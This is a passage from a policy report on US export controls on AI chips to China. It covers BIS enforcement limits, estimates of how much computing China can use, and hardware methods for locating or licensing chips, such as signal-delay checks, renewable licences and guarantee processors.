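Sellers also have to work out who owns the buyer. The affiliates rule, now suspended, extended the Entity List to any business at least half owned by listed companies, counting their stakes together. If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a Singapore trader and another owned 25 per cent, a supplier had to treat the trader as listed. A stake of less than half was a warning sign that the supplier had to investigate.

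BIS suspended the rule as part of a trade truce in which China suspended new restrictions on rare-earth exports. The rule will return after 10 January 2027 unless the government extends the suspension again. Until it returns, a subsidiary that is legally separate from a listed company generally falls outside the listing, although its ownership still counts as a warning sign.

When BIS listed Megaspeed, it had to name each of the six affiliates. A subsidiary that Megaspeed founded tomorrow would not be on the list, though it would still need a licence under the November rule to buy advanced chips in Malaysia or Singapore. Bringing back the rule on affiliates would make this evasion harder, although a smuggler could still use a company owned by a friend. It would also require sellers to trace ownership through countries with poor public records.

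### What BIS can check

BIS had a budget of $191 million in fiscal 2025, and the administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027. Avellar and Grunewald think even the larger budget would not fully close the gap between the bureau's duties and its resources.

The gap is widest abroad, where BIS relies on about a dozen export control officers. For years, one officer covered both South-East Asia and Australasia. In fiscal 2023, BIS completed about 1,500 end-use checks, in which officials confirm that a buyer exists and has the goods. Those checks covered everything BIS controls, from aircraft parts to chemicals, so only a fraction of them were for AI chips.

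An inspector also needs to know what should be in the building. Avellar and Grunewald point out that BIS's licence and export records show what has been shipped to a company, but not what it holds today. The general record-keeping rules do not require inventory logs. Operators approved under BIS's data-centre programme had to keep such logs and report twice a year until BIS ended the programme.

BIS's technology is also out of date. Avellar and Grunewald suggest an online system that would automatically compare licences, invoices, shipping records and warehouse receipts. It would catch contradictions between a buyer's documents, but not consistent forgeries. Because BIS is so short of staff, they also suggest that it accredit private auditors, which it does not yet do. The auditors would need strong protection from the companies that pay them.

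To guard against replica servers, they advise inspectors to check the identity of everyone who meets them on site, examine labels for tampering and confirm that the equipment works. They also propose asking owners to return a few randomly chosen chips at short notice, which an owner with only replicas could not do. Remote location checks, which depend on the chips' own hardware, could reduce the number of visits.

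### Missing chips under a pause

If the aim is to keep China behind, the government can tolerate some smuggling. A hundred thousand smuggled H100s would help Chinese developers, but they would still be short if they wanted millions, and they would have paid smugglers a premium. A limit on training leaves much less room for smuggling, because the number of chips that matters is the number needed to exceed the limit, whatever anyone's total supply.

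Lui's single order of 27 servers would have contained 216 H100s. Running at 40 per cent of full speed, they would need about four and a half months to reach 10^24 operations, the threshold at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans training. All the servers he allegedly sent, about 8,500 H100s judging by their value, could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in just under a year. Most of these cases would be harmless only under the proposals with a ceiling of 10^27 operations. The Super Micro intermediary's $2.5 billion could buy 71,000 H100s, which could reach even that ceiling in about 14 months.

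Random checks become difficult at this scale. If a share *f* of the chips on a register is missing, an inspector who asks to see *n* of them has this chance of discovering the problem:

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

At a site where 1 per cent of the chips are missing, checking 300 gives a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is gone. But if 1,000 chips were missing from Epoch's world total of 20.2 million (0.005 per cent), the same chance would take about 60,000 checks. Inspectors with good intelligence could get by with fewer checks by concentrating on suspicious owners and small sites. Sampling from a register would not reveal unregistered chips.

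Advocates of a pause can fairly reply that a treaty would change who helps with enforcement. A Chinese company that buys smuggled H100s today breaks American rules, and the Chinese government has little reason to help BIS find the chips. If China joined the treaty, its police and inspectors would be looking for them too. Hidden chips also need electricity, spare parts and skilled engineers, and any of those engineers might reveal them.

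Past smuggling would still make the first months of such an agreement harder. Companies that hold smuggled chips have spent years hiding them from American officials. To declare the chips, they would have to trust a promise that they would not be prosecuted or have the hardware seized. Without an amnesty, these companies would have the strongest reason to stay silent, and theirs are the chips inspectors most need to find.

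## Whether the controls limit the computing China can use

Chinese companies get AI computing from four sources: smuggled chips, chips bought legally, chips rented in foreign data centres, and chips designed in China. By late 2026 these together probably came to between 4 and 6 million H100-equivalents. That is well below what the companies want, but it is growing fast.

### Four sources of computing

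In April 2026, two writers at ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, each estimated China's total computing power. For ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, Aqib Zakaria tried to count every chip China had obtained by any route. Nick Corvino worked out how much computing Chinese companies needed to train and run their models. Zakaria got about 2.7 million H100-equivalents and Corvino 2.8 million, according to Corvino's ChinaTalk article. They had not shared their numbers beforehand, but Corvino admits that his method involved a lot of guesswork and that both estimates could be wrong.

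The research firm IDC and the Chinese server maker Inspur forecast a similar figure. They expect China to reach about 2,577 × 10^18 operations a second this year, according to Global Times' *China’s intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026*. If those are 16-bit operations, that equals the computing power of 2.6 million H100s.

The Institute for Progress gives a higher figure, 4.6 million, and expects 8.8 million in 2027. It counts Chinese-made chips, legal imports, smuggled chips and computing rented from foreign clouds, according to *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a summary of a South China Morning Post story by the Russian trade site ServerNews. Rented computing makes up 1 million of the 4.6 million (22 per cent) and 2.8 million of the 8.8 million (32 per cent). Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites similar shares from Nikkei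 Asia, a quarter by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027. The Institute used its forecast to call for tighter limits on cloud access, so the 2027 figures probably don't include the effect of the November rule.

ServerNews adds that American designs would supply about 65 per cent of the 2027 total. If all the rented chips are American, the total divides almost evenly into three:

| Source in 2027 | H100-equivalents | Share |
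|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 2.8 million | 32% |
| American designs inside China, bought or smuggled | 2.9 million | 33% |
| Other designs, mostly Chinese | 3.1 million | 35% |

Even the current rented share is uncertain. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* put it at roughly a fifth in November 2026, after estimating more than a third in April. Cloud companies do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers, and *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* reports no known case of a company telling the US government either.

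Rented chips matter more for training than their one-fifth share suggests, because they sit in larger clusters than most Chinese-made chips do. ChinaTalk estimates that they provide a third of the computing China can use to train its most advanced models, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, concluded that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group had built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which they could only have rented or smuggled. The rented chips are also concentrated in a few places, with three sites in Johor holding about 94 per cent of the foreign computing that Epoch AI tracks at sites linked to Chinese tenants.

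Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 290,000 to 1.6 million H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025 (90 per cent range). The median estimate, 660,000, would have been about a third of China's computing at the time. Indictments and press investigations alone account for nearly 300,000.

### Legal sales

Legal sales of Nvidia's data-centre chips to China have almost stopped. Nvidia sold about $4.6 billion worth of H20 chips in the quarter to April 2025, most of it before the licence requirement took effect. It sold about $50 million worth in the quarter to October 2025, after the US government had promised licences.

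Much the same happened with the H200. The administration had licensed nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, but US officials said in July 2026 that the number of Nvidia processors shipped was "trivial", according to The Business Times' *Chinese AI chipmakers poised to gain from Beijing’s tech push*. By November Nvidia had stopped selling the H200 under these licences.

Much of this is because Beijing told Chinese technology companies to find alternatives to Nvidia's chips. They seem to be complying. Chinese executives surveyed by Bloomberg Intelligence in June planned to spend 46 per cent of their AI chip budgets on local products over the next year, up from 30 per cent. But ByteDance and Alibaba still want American chips if they can keep them outside China. They applied to buy 1.12 million H200s for their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. ChinaTalk notes that approval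 would have roughly doubled China's pool of rented computing, but BIS returned the applications without action.

Chinese companies also buy Nvidia's weaker cards, which need no licence. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, citing the Financial Times, says these companies bought more than a million gaming and workstation cards in 2026. They have ordered over 6 million of one newer card, at least twice as many as Nvidia can reportedly make in 2027. Most of these cards suit simpler work, such as processing a user's prompt before an AI model writes its answer.

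### Chips made in China

Tom's Hardware puts the year's supply of Chinese chips at up to 3.5 million, including 1.6 million from Huawei, about a million from Alibaba and Baidu, and 300,000 from Cambricon. Demand is far above 5 million. About a million of the chips come from overseas factories, and that supply is now in doubt. ChinaTalk cites a Financial Times report that TSMC and Samsung began pausing shipments to ByteDance, Baidu and others after the November rule tightened the conditions for foundries.

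Chinese output is much smaller when measured by computing power. David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, cites an Institute for Progress estimate that Huawei will make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, compared with 6.89 million for the United States. At 16-bit precision, a B300 has about two and a half times the computing power of an H100, so Huawei's output would be between 155,000 and 400,000 H100-equivalents.

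That is hard to reconcile with 1.6 million Huawei chips, unless the 1.6 million figure counts dies. Each Ascend 910C contains two dies, and The Business Times cites a Huawei plan to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. If each 910C performs at 80 per cent of an H100, together they would be equivalent to 480,000 H100s.

Other estimates of Huawei's share are similarly low. The Council on Foreign Relations assumed that Huawei would make 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, which it considered very aggressive. Huawei's output would still fall from 4 to 2 per cent of Nvidia's, because Nvidia's chips are improving faster. Epoch AI also expects less than 4 per cent this year. It rates the Ascend 950, which it calls Huawei's most powerful chip, at about half an H100. (The 80 per cent for the older 910C must be on a different measure.)

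Huawei makes up for weaker chips by joining more of them together. It says it has installed more than 1,000 Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoDs, each of which can link 384 chips. The Institute for Progress wrote in 2025 that Huawei did not plan to match Nvidia's H200 before the last quarter of 2027. Huawei now says its Ascend 960DT training chip will be available in the first quarter of that year, three quarters earlier than planned. Epoch AI nevertheless expects Huawei to trail Nvidia by three to four years until at least 2030.

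A lack of advanced chipmaking equipment limits the quality of Chinese chips, and a shortage of memory limits their number. Huawei's main manufacturer, SMIC, cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines, and the Council on Foreign Relations describes it as stuck at 7 nanometres. The research firm SemiAnalysis forecast that SMIC's production capacity would stop being the bottleneck by the end of 2025, since 20,000 wafers a month could yield millions of dies for Huawei's Ascend chips. SMIC had at least twice that capacity at 7 nanometres and below. But the dies also need high-bandwidth memory, which the December 2024 rule made hard to buy separately. Epoch AI considers memory the key bottleneck and does not expect Chinese factories to make enough of it for Huawei to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

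### Do the controls hold Chinese developers back?

Prices are the most direct evidence that Chinese companies can't get the computing they want. Tom's Hardware reports that a B300 rack recently sold for $2.8 million in China, compared with about $600,000 elsewhere. Few buyers would pay nearly five times the normal price if they had a good alternative.

The effect on Chinese models is much harder to see. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by four to 14 months, with an average of seven. *China's AI runs on American chips*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, puts the current lag at six and a half months and says the US has roughly 16 times as much computing power as China. If computing power alone determined the lag, such a large advantage ought to produce a longer one.

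One explanation, from RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), is that controls affect a whole industry more than any single training run. A developer short of chips can put most of them into its best model, leaving fewer for experiments and customers. Comparing only the best models would then miss most of the damage.

Chinese developers also learn from American models through distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a more capable one. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI* cites Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who thinks China's lag behind the US could almost double without distillation. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that the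 lag would grow from six or seven months to 13 or 14 if Chinese developers could not follow American work at all. That would rule out published techniques, stolen secrets and hired researchers as well as distillation. Both figures are informed guesses, because nobody has observed Chinese AI without these influences.

Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese developers have made progress despite them through talent, loopholes and distillation. The company competes with those developers and campaigns for tighter controls. Its explanation is plausible but convenient, since it would fit either a wide or a narrow gap between US and Chinese AI.

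Chinese AI companies also have less computing than their American rivals because they have less money. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told a House committee in April 2026 that limited capital as well as limited computing had shaped China's approach to AI. According to 80,000 Hours, China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do. They would have fewer chips than their American rivals even if Nvidia could sell them any of its products. Liang Wenfeng's remark that DeepSeek lacked chips rather than money may not be true of the others.

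The November rule on rented computing has not yet provided a cleaner test. Lin reports in *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* that Zhipu's GLM-5.5 model, expected in November, is late and may slip to the first quarter of 2027 or beyond. But the model was already late a week after the rule took effect, when existing leases still had almost three months to run, so the rule can't explain much of the delay so far. A person familiar with Moonshot said that its major releases, now about six months apart, could come more than a year apart if the company lost all its foreign computing.

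American developers also began blocking distillation more effectively that autumn. Anthropic says it has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent so far, but that the new measures may not stay effective. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, suggests that the lag could grow to nine months because of both the controls and the crackdown on distillation. The two causes would be difficult to separate, but Chan told Lin that blocking distillation mainly affects the later stages of training used for intermediate releases, while losing rented computing affects the large initial runs behind new flagship models. Delays to flagship models would therefore be stronger evidence of the controls’ effect than delays to intermediate releases.

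ChinaTalk has modelled the rule's possible effect on China's computing, but not on the quality of Chinese models. It estimates that, by the end of 2028, China would reach a given level of frontier computing a little over a month later for every 10 percentage points of its rented computing that the rule stops. The six-month delay in the article's title would require the rule to stop roughly half of that rented computing. The rule could easily stop less if BIS reads the exemption for recommender systems broadly. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a company that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance, whose video apps depend on recommender systems.

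### Do the controls speed up Chinese self-sufficiency?

Chinese investment in chips has grown since the United States introduced the controls in 2022, but it was already growing before then. China's main state fund for the industry raised about 139 billion yuan in 2014 and 204 billion in 2019. Its third round, in 2024, raised 344 billion, the largest increase so far. Huawei launched its first Ascend 910 in 2019, three years before BIS restricted AI chips, although the United States had already put Huawei on the Entity List.

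Chinese chip designers' sales have changed more sharply. Cambricon's revenue was about 0.7 billion yuan in all of 2022 and 2.9 billion in the first half of 2025. Moore Threads, another chip designer, expected its revenue to grow by as much as 149 per cent in the first half of 2026. Morgan Stanley estimates that China met 42 per cent of its demand for AI chips in 2025 and will meet 70 per cent by 2030. The government plans to spend 2 trillion yuan, about $295 billion, on data centres over five years, with local suppliers providing at least 80 per cent of the technology.

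Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* (2025) says only that the controls correlate with faster Chinese production. That caution is sensible, since ChatGPT appeared less than two months after BIS announced the controls and demand for AI chips rose everywhere. Nvidia's data-centre revenue went from about $15 billion in the year to January 2023 to $115 billion two years later. Cambricon would probably have grown a good deal even without the controls. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) also describes a broad programme of state support for AI, from an $8.2 billion fund for start-ups to subsidised computing, which the government might have pursued anyway.

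When Washington allowed sales of the H200 in 2026, Beijing responded by pushing companies towards Chinese chips. The Institute for Progress had predicted that China would create demand for its own chips whatever the United States sold. Loosening the controls now probably would not reverse China's drive for self-sufficiency. But the controls may have contributed to that drive, because Beijing may distrust American supply after Washington cut it off before. The Morningstar analyst Phelix Lee thinks that Jensen Huang, by arguing for sales to China, alerted Beijing to the danger of depending on American chips.

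The controls may also be strengthening Chinese makers of chipmaking machines. According to American Affairs, a policy journal, the need to replace Nvidia and other American suppliers now drives China's effort to develop its own machines. If that effort succeeds, the equipment controls will lose much of their effect on China's chip output.

The leading Chinese developers still rely mainly on Nvidia, as Blablová and Rahman found for Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and DeepSeek. Singh reports that DeepSeek plans to train its V5 model mainly on Huawei's Ascend 950 in 2027. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Lin that 2027 is critical because it will show whether Huawei's systems can sustain long training runs reliably. Chan expects Chinese models to fall further behind American ones at first, but also expects the shift to Chinese hardware to make China's AI industry harder to cut off later.

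### How much of China's computing a US licence could stop

A licence requirement applies only to future shipments. The United States could fairly quickly use it to restrict the third of China's computing that is rented, since data centres in Johor need new American chips to grow. For American chips already in China, the requirement can only prevent additions and replacements. It does not directly restrict chips that China designs and makes itself, though controls on memory and equipment can limit how many China makes.

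Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 study by a research firm, estimates how much this third category could matter. It compares the computing installed in the United States with the total available to Chinese companies in 2030, under two American policies and two rates of growth in Chinese chip production:

| US policy | Chinese production grows slowly | Chinese production grows quickly |
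|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies rent through large American cloud companies | US has 5 times as much | US has 3 times as much |
| Strict enforcement, with no H200 sales | US has 17 times as much | US has 5 times as much |

Strict enforcement more than triples the American advantage if Chinese production grows slowly, but doesn't even double it if production grows quickly.

Supporters of denial would welcome an advantage of 17 times, but it would not keep China below a ceiling on training. Even at the low estimate of 155,000 H100-equivalents, one year of Huawei's output could complete about 19 training runs of 10^26 operations in the following year, or more than 1,900 runs of 10^24 operations, the size at which Scher and colleagues would ban training. Huawei's chips may run less efficiently than this assumes, but they would have to be thousands of times less efficient to keep China below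 the treaty's limit, which only the Chinese government could enforce on them.

The controls are more useful for a temporary American slowdown. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the current lag is a poor guide to what would happen in a slowdown. They distinguish the abilities Chinese developers produce with their own chips, talent and data from those derived from the United States, for example through smuggled chips and distillation. If American companies slowed down, Chinese developers would have fewer new American models to learn from, and their progress would depend more on their own chips, talent and data.

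ChinaTalk concludes from similar reasoning that limits on American developers would use up much of the US lead but probably not all of it. It adds that each step in ability takes several times more computing than the last, so American companies could give up a large share of their computing and lose relatively little ability. This conclusion assumes that American models keep improving, only more slowly. If American development stopped completely, Chinese developers would eventually match the best American models even without speeding up, and the more chips China makes, the sooner they would do so.

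## Whether chips can be located and limited by their own hardware

BIS has about a dozen officers abroad to check that chips are at the locations listed in their licences, so engineers have looked for ways to make the hardware do some of that work. A chip could confirm its location over the network, stop running unless an authority renews its permission, or carry a second processor that enforces agreed rules.

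Ansari sorts 20 hardware-level controls by readiness. Governments could use inspections now. Location checks in software are "near-term", meaning they need engineering but no new research. Expiring licences and rule-enforcing processors still need research and development. A system in which several governments must jointly approve each training run is speculative. Ansari worked from published material, so a chip company may have made further progress that it hasn't disclosed.

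### Inspections, cameras and return requests

Avellar and Grunewald rate six ways of checking where chips are:

| Method | Already in use? | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Relatively established | Low | Not invasive |
| On-site inspection | Established | High | Invasive |
| Fixed video cameras | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive, for set-up only |
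| Video tour directed by an auditor | Relatively established | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Short-notice return of chosen chips | Novel | High | Relatively invasive |
| Location by signal delay | Novel | High | Not invasive |

"High" means that state-linked buyers, companies using shell firms and professional smugglers would all find the method hard to evade. The ratings are judgements rather than trial results. The replicas in the Super Micro case allegedly got past the company's own audit, so an inspection deserves a high rating only if inspectors do more than read labels. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers as a first screen, then switching on a sample of chips and confirming each one's identity with the secret key inside it.

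BIS would choose chips for return by picking serial numbers at random, and owners would have 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Avellar and Grunewald expect little disruption, because data centres already replace faulty chips. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45 per cent a year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace about 45 a year. Asking the site to return 300, which would give a 95 per cent chance of noticing if 1 per cent of its chips were missing, would mean nearly seven times as many swaps as usual. The burden is much lighter if BIS spreads the 300 requests over a whole country.

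Checking a server room by camera is cheaper than visiting it, but AI can now generate a convincing live video of one. An auditor can make the video harder to fake by asking staff to do something unscripted, such as holding up a code or opening a particular rack. The cameras can also sign their footage cryptographically, and each one can be placed in view of another.

All these methods work best on sites that inspectors already know about. The International Atomic Energy Agency relied heavily on inspecting declared facilities in the 1980s, and it missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme.

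### Locating a chip by signal delay

Nvidia's H100 and later chips each contain a unique secret key. To check a chip's location, a landmark server (a trusted computer at a known place) sends it a random number. The chip signs the number with its key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. The signature identifies the chip, and the random number shows that the reply is new.

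Light in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond, two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum. The signal has to travel both ways, so:

maximum distance in kilometres = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

A reply after 10 milliseconds means the chip is within a circle of radius 1,000 kilometres around the server. With several servers, the chip must be where all their circles overlap. Each millisecond the chip spends on the signature adds 100 kilometres to a circle's radius.

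Suppose a licence allows a chip to be in Johor, Malaysia, about 25 kilometres from a landmark server in Singapore. If the chip's reply reaches the server after 2 milliseconds, the chip is within 200 kilometres of it, so it could be in Singapore, southern Malaysia or part of Indonesia. It is not in China, because a reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least 26 milliseconds.

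Now suppose a chip is supposed to be in Hanoi, and a server in the same city gets its reply after 4 milliseconds because the network takes an indirect route. The chip could be anywhere within 400 kilometres of the server, including the Chinese city of Nanning, which is a little over 300 kilometres from Hanoi. A better connection with a 1-millisecond reply would rule out China, because the Chinese border is more than 100 kilometres from Hanoi.

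A slow reply proves much less than a quick one, because congestion, an indirect route or a deliberate delay can make a nearby chip look distant. A long delay therefore gives inspectors a reason to visit, but doesn't show that the chip has left the country. Avellar and Grunewald also warn that an adversary might interfere with the network or the landmark servers. They recommend recording each chip's expected site and placing many servers around countries with a high risk of diversion.

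The method also cannot locate a chip until somebody installs it and connects it to a network, so a smuggler who diverts a shipment in transit has time to move the chips before the method can locate them. Nobody will notice that a diverted chip has failed to report unless they expected it to report from a particular place.

#### Tests and costs

According to Avellar and Grunewald, engineers have built a rudimentary version for the H100. The most detailed measurements come from Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, who rented Nvidia chips and timed signals between the machines and public measuring stations around the world:

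| Machine | Stations that gave a result | Result | False locations ruled out |
|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 169 | Within 44 km of its stated site | 11 of 11 |
| V100, an older chip | 167 | Within 270 km of its stated site | 11 of 11 |
| Machine in Sofia, sparser measurement | 30 | Circle with a radius of 3,168 km | 9 of 11 |

The two measurements differed in precision mostly because of the number of nearby stations. The station closest to the B200 got a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, which means the chip was at most 79 kilometres away. In the Sofia measurement, the circles could not rule out Reykjavik. Alpay and Alpay had to discard one station in the B200 test that reported an impossibly short delay, apparently because its registered location was wrong.

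These tests located the host computers, whose operators were not trying to deceive anyone. Alpay and Alpay identified chips without secret keys, using small differences in how quickly each chip's processing cores reach its memory. They warn that an owner with physical control can refuse to run the test.

The secret key is vulnerable to a well-equipped government. Nvidia did not design its security features to withstand advanced physical attacks, and Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could falsify the chip's location. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, therefore tried to identify chips by tiny manufacturing differences rather than by a key. In their test, a chip's processing cores race to update a shared counter, and the order in which they finish differs from chip to chip. The server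 sends a new starting number each time, so an old result cannot be reused.

In a test with 24 H200s, a single run identified the right chip 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better of two runs raised this to 100 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval extends down to 98.5 per cent, a rate at which a million checks would produce 15,000 errors. Tee and Happel have not yet shown that a chip's fingerprint stays the same as it ages or its temperature changes.

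Each run also takes about 2.9 seconds, and a 1 per cent variation in that time, or 29 milliseconds, would shift the estimated location by 2,900 kilometres, more than the distance from Singapore to Shenzhen. The fingerprint would still identify the chip that answered, but locating it would require a much faster exchange.

Location checks are cheap compared with the chips. Avellar and Grunewald put the firmware at under $1 million and the landmark servers at $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even $12.5 million would buy only about 360 H100s. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026) reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, concluded in September 2026 that such checks were the cheapest of the options in the Chip Security Act.

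### Nvidia's location software

Nvidia already does part of this with Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring service for owners of its data-centre chips. The owner installs a small program that sends Nvidia data on each chip's identity, health, power use and workload level. The program can't change a chip's settings, and Nvidia planned to publish its code so that customers could inspect it.

Nvidia emphasises maintenance when it describes its software for tracking AI chips. *Nvidia develops software based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* (Tom's Hardware, citing Reuters) reports that the software also times messages between customers' machines and Nvidia's servers. This lets it estimate a chip's location about as precisely as ordinary internet services locate a computer. That should usually be enough to identify the country, but Nvidia has not published an error rate.

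The software was optional until November, when Nvidia decided to require it for foreign neoclouds. It covers more than 100,000 chips, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. That is about half a per cent of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's count. Nvidia will also visit customers after delivery, but it has not said what happens to a company that refuses, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

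The service can check a chip's signed identity only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. On the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200, it offers monitoring without that check. Most known smuggling cases involve Hopper or older chips, and the H200 is the main chip the United States has been willing to license for China.

Nvidia seems able to do more. Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsors the Chip Security Act, said Nvidia representatives told him privately that the company could meet the bill's requirements. Their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Foster wants the bill to pass and has nothing in writing, but his account fits the product Nvidia now sells.

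### Licences that a chip must renew

A renewable licence would stop a chip from running without continued approval, whereas knowing that the chip is in Shenzhen would not. The chip holds an allowance, in days or in operations, that shrinks as it runs. Before the allowance runs out, the chip produces a random number. The licensing authority signs a message containing that number and a new allowance, and the chip checks the signature against a key built into its circuits. If no valid message arrives, the chip stops or slows down.

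James Petrie, a researcher on hardware security, has published the most detailed design. He would spread thousands of small licence-checking circuits across the chip, each controlling a piece of logic that the chip needs to work. Each circuit takes about 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 circuits would use half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari thinks the real overhead would be higher once engineers added protection against physical attacks. RAND has described a milder version in which a chip without a valid licence drops to 1 per cent of its normal speed. Intel already sells a similar service that unlocks features of its processors.

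The H100 contains some of the necessary parts, including a key that Nvidia fuses into the chip at the factory, a start-up process that accepts only signed firmware, and counters that record the number of operations it performs. But Nvidia built the counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them weak protection against a dishonest owner. A licence check based on these features could be ready fairly soon. A check that could withstand a hostile government with the chip in its own laboratory would need new hardware, and nobody has yet manufactured Petrie's circuits.

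Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such circuits, and that it would take another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. If work began in January 2027, the system would be ready between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Ansari expects chipmaking to stay concentrated enough for governments to impose such designs until sometime between 2032 and 2036, so a slow start could make the project pointless.

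The length of the licence matters a great deal for a pause, because diverted chips could keep running until their licences expired. If smugglers diverted the 216 H100s in Greg Lui's alleged order just after their licences had been renewed for 90 days, the chips could perform about 6.7 × 10^23 operations at 40 per cent of full speed before they stopped. That is two-thirds of the level at which Scher and colleagues' draft treaty bans training. With 8,500 diverted chips, smugglers would reach the treaty's level in less than four days. Shorter licences would limit how much computing diverted chips could do, but every legitimate data centre would then depend on the licensing authority being available almost all the time.

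Measuring the allowance in operations does not solve this by itself. An H100 performs about 10^21 operations in a month at 40 per cent of full speed, so the monthly allowances of 1,000 chips add up to the treaty's limit of 10^24. The authority would also have to know which chips were working together and what they were doing.

US law is not close to requiring any of this. Infobae points out that the Chip Security Act would only require a way to locate chips. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced processors and make each processor check its licence before it connects.

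### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

A more ambitious design could show what a chip is computing, or prevent forbidden uses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes placing a "guarantee processor" between the AI chip and everything outside it, which could read all the data and instructions that enter or leave the chip. A tamper-proof enclosure would hold both processors and the memory. If someone broke into it, the enclosure would erase the secret keys and could also permanently disable the chip.

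The guarantee processor could simply keep signed records, or it could enforce rules as well. For a limit on training, the process might run as follows:

1. The processors on all the chips in a run count the operations and identify one another, so that their owner can't leave any out or count the same work twice.
2. They sign a statement of the total, which may include a digital fingerprint of the training data but not the data itself.
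3. Inspectors check the signatures and compare the total with the limit.
4. If governments have agreed on enforcement, the processors stop the chips when the run reaches the limit.

The developer could prove that it had obeyed the limit without showing anyone its model. This would be useful to countries that don't trust each other, because inspectors who can read a rival's code can also steal it.

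No working prototype exists. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that manufacturers could add the processor to future AI chips, either on its own piece of silicon or as part of another. The processor would need a reliable clock and enough speed to keep up with the chip's data. Ansari notes that nobody has published an estimate of how much adding it would slow the chip. In 2024 Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips, but Petrie and his co-designers expect strong physical security to take several years.

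### What helps export enforcement and what helps a pause

A location check shows whether a chip is in Texas or Johor, but not whether its operator is using it to answer customers' questions or to train a model above an agreed limit. Location is often the most important fact for export enforcement, but in a pause it would only help inspectors decide where to look.

| Mechanism | Needs new silicon? | Use in export enforcement | Use in a pause |
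|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | No | Confirms that chips are at the licensed site | Also checks use, if inspectors may examine the machines |
| Location by signal delay | Not for recent chips | Reveals some diverted chips | Helps keep a chip register accurate |
| Renewable licence | Yes, for strong security | Stops a diverted chip when its licence expires | Could stop chips in any country, including the United States |
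| Secure count of operations | Yes | Little | Shows whether a run exceeds the limit |
| Guarantee processor | Yes, or an added enclosure | Could check location and some conditions on use | Could prove or enforce compliance with a training limit |

Supporters of denial and supporters of a pause could therefore fund the first three together. Secure counting of operations and proof of what a model was trained on are useful mainly for a pause, so export enforcement gives chip companies little reason to develop them. Ansari considers both among the most important mechanisms for a treaty.

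A rougher method for rented data centres needs no new hardware. Avellar and Grunewald suggest estimating how much computing a customer did by multiplying the number of chips used by their top speed, the time they ran and the average share of that speed they reached, then comparing the result with the customer's bills. They rate the method "medium". It would miss computing done on chips that a company owns, and most leading American developers own some of theirs. It also can't distinguish training from other work.

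### Kill switches and back doors

Nvidia's main objection is that a kill switch is itself a security flaw. David Reber, its chief security officer, argued in August 2025 that hackers and hostile governments could find and use any hidden control in a chip. His example was the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption device with built-in access for the authorities. Researchers found weaknesses in it. When Nvidia announced its monitoring service that December, it again said its processors had no hardware tracking, kill switches or back doors.

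The objection is strong when applied to remote shutdown. If millions of chips needed regular licences, an attack on the authority that issues them could eventually stop AI services in hospitals and banks. Anyone who stole the signing key could issue licences for smuggled chips. Petrie's design makes it harder to disable the licence checks on a chip, but it does not protect the authority.

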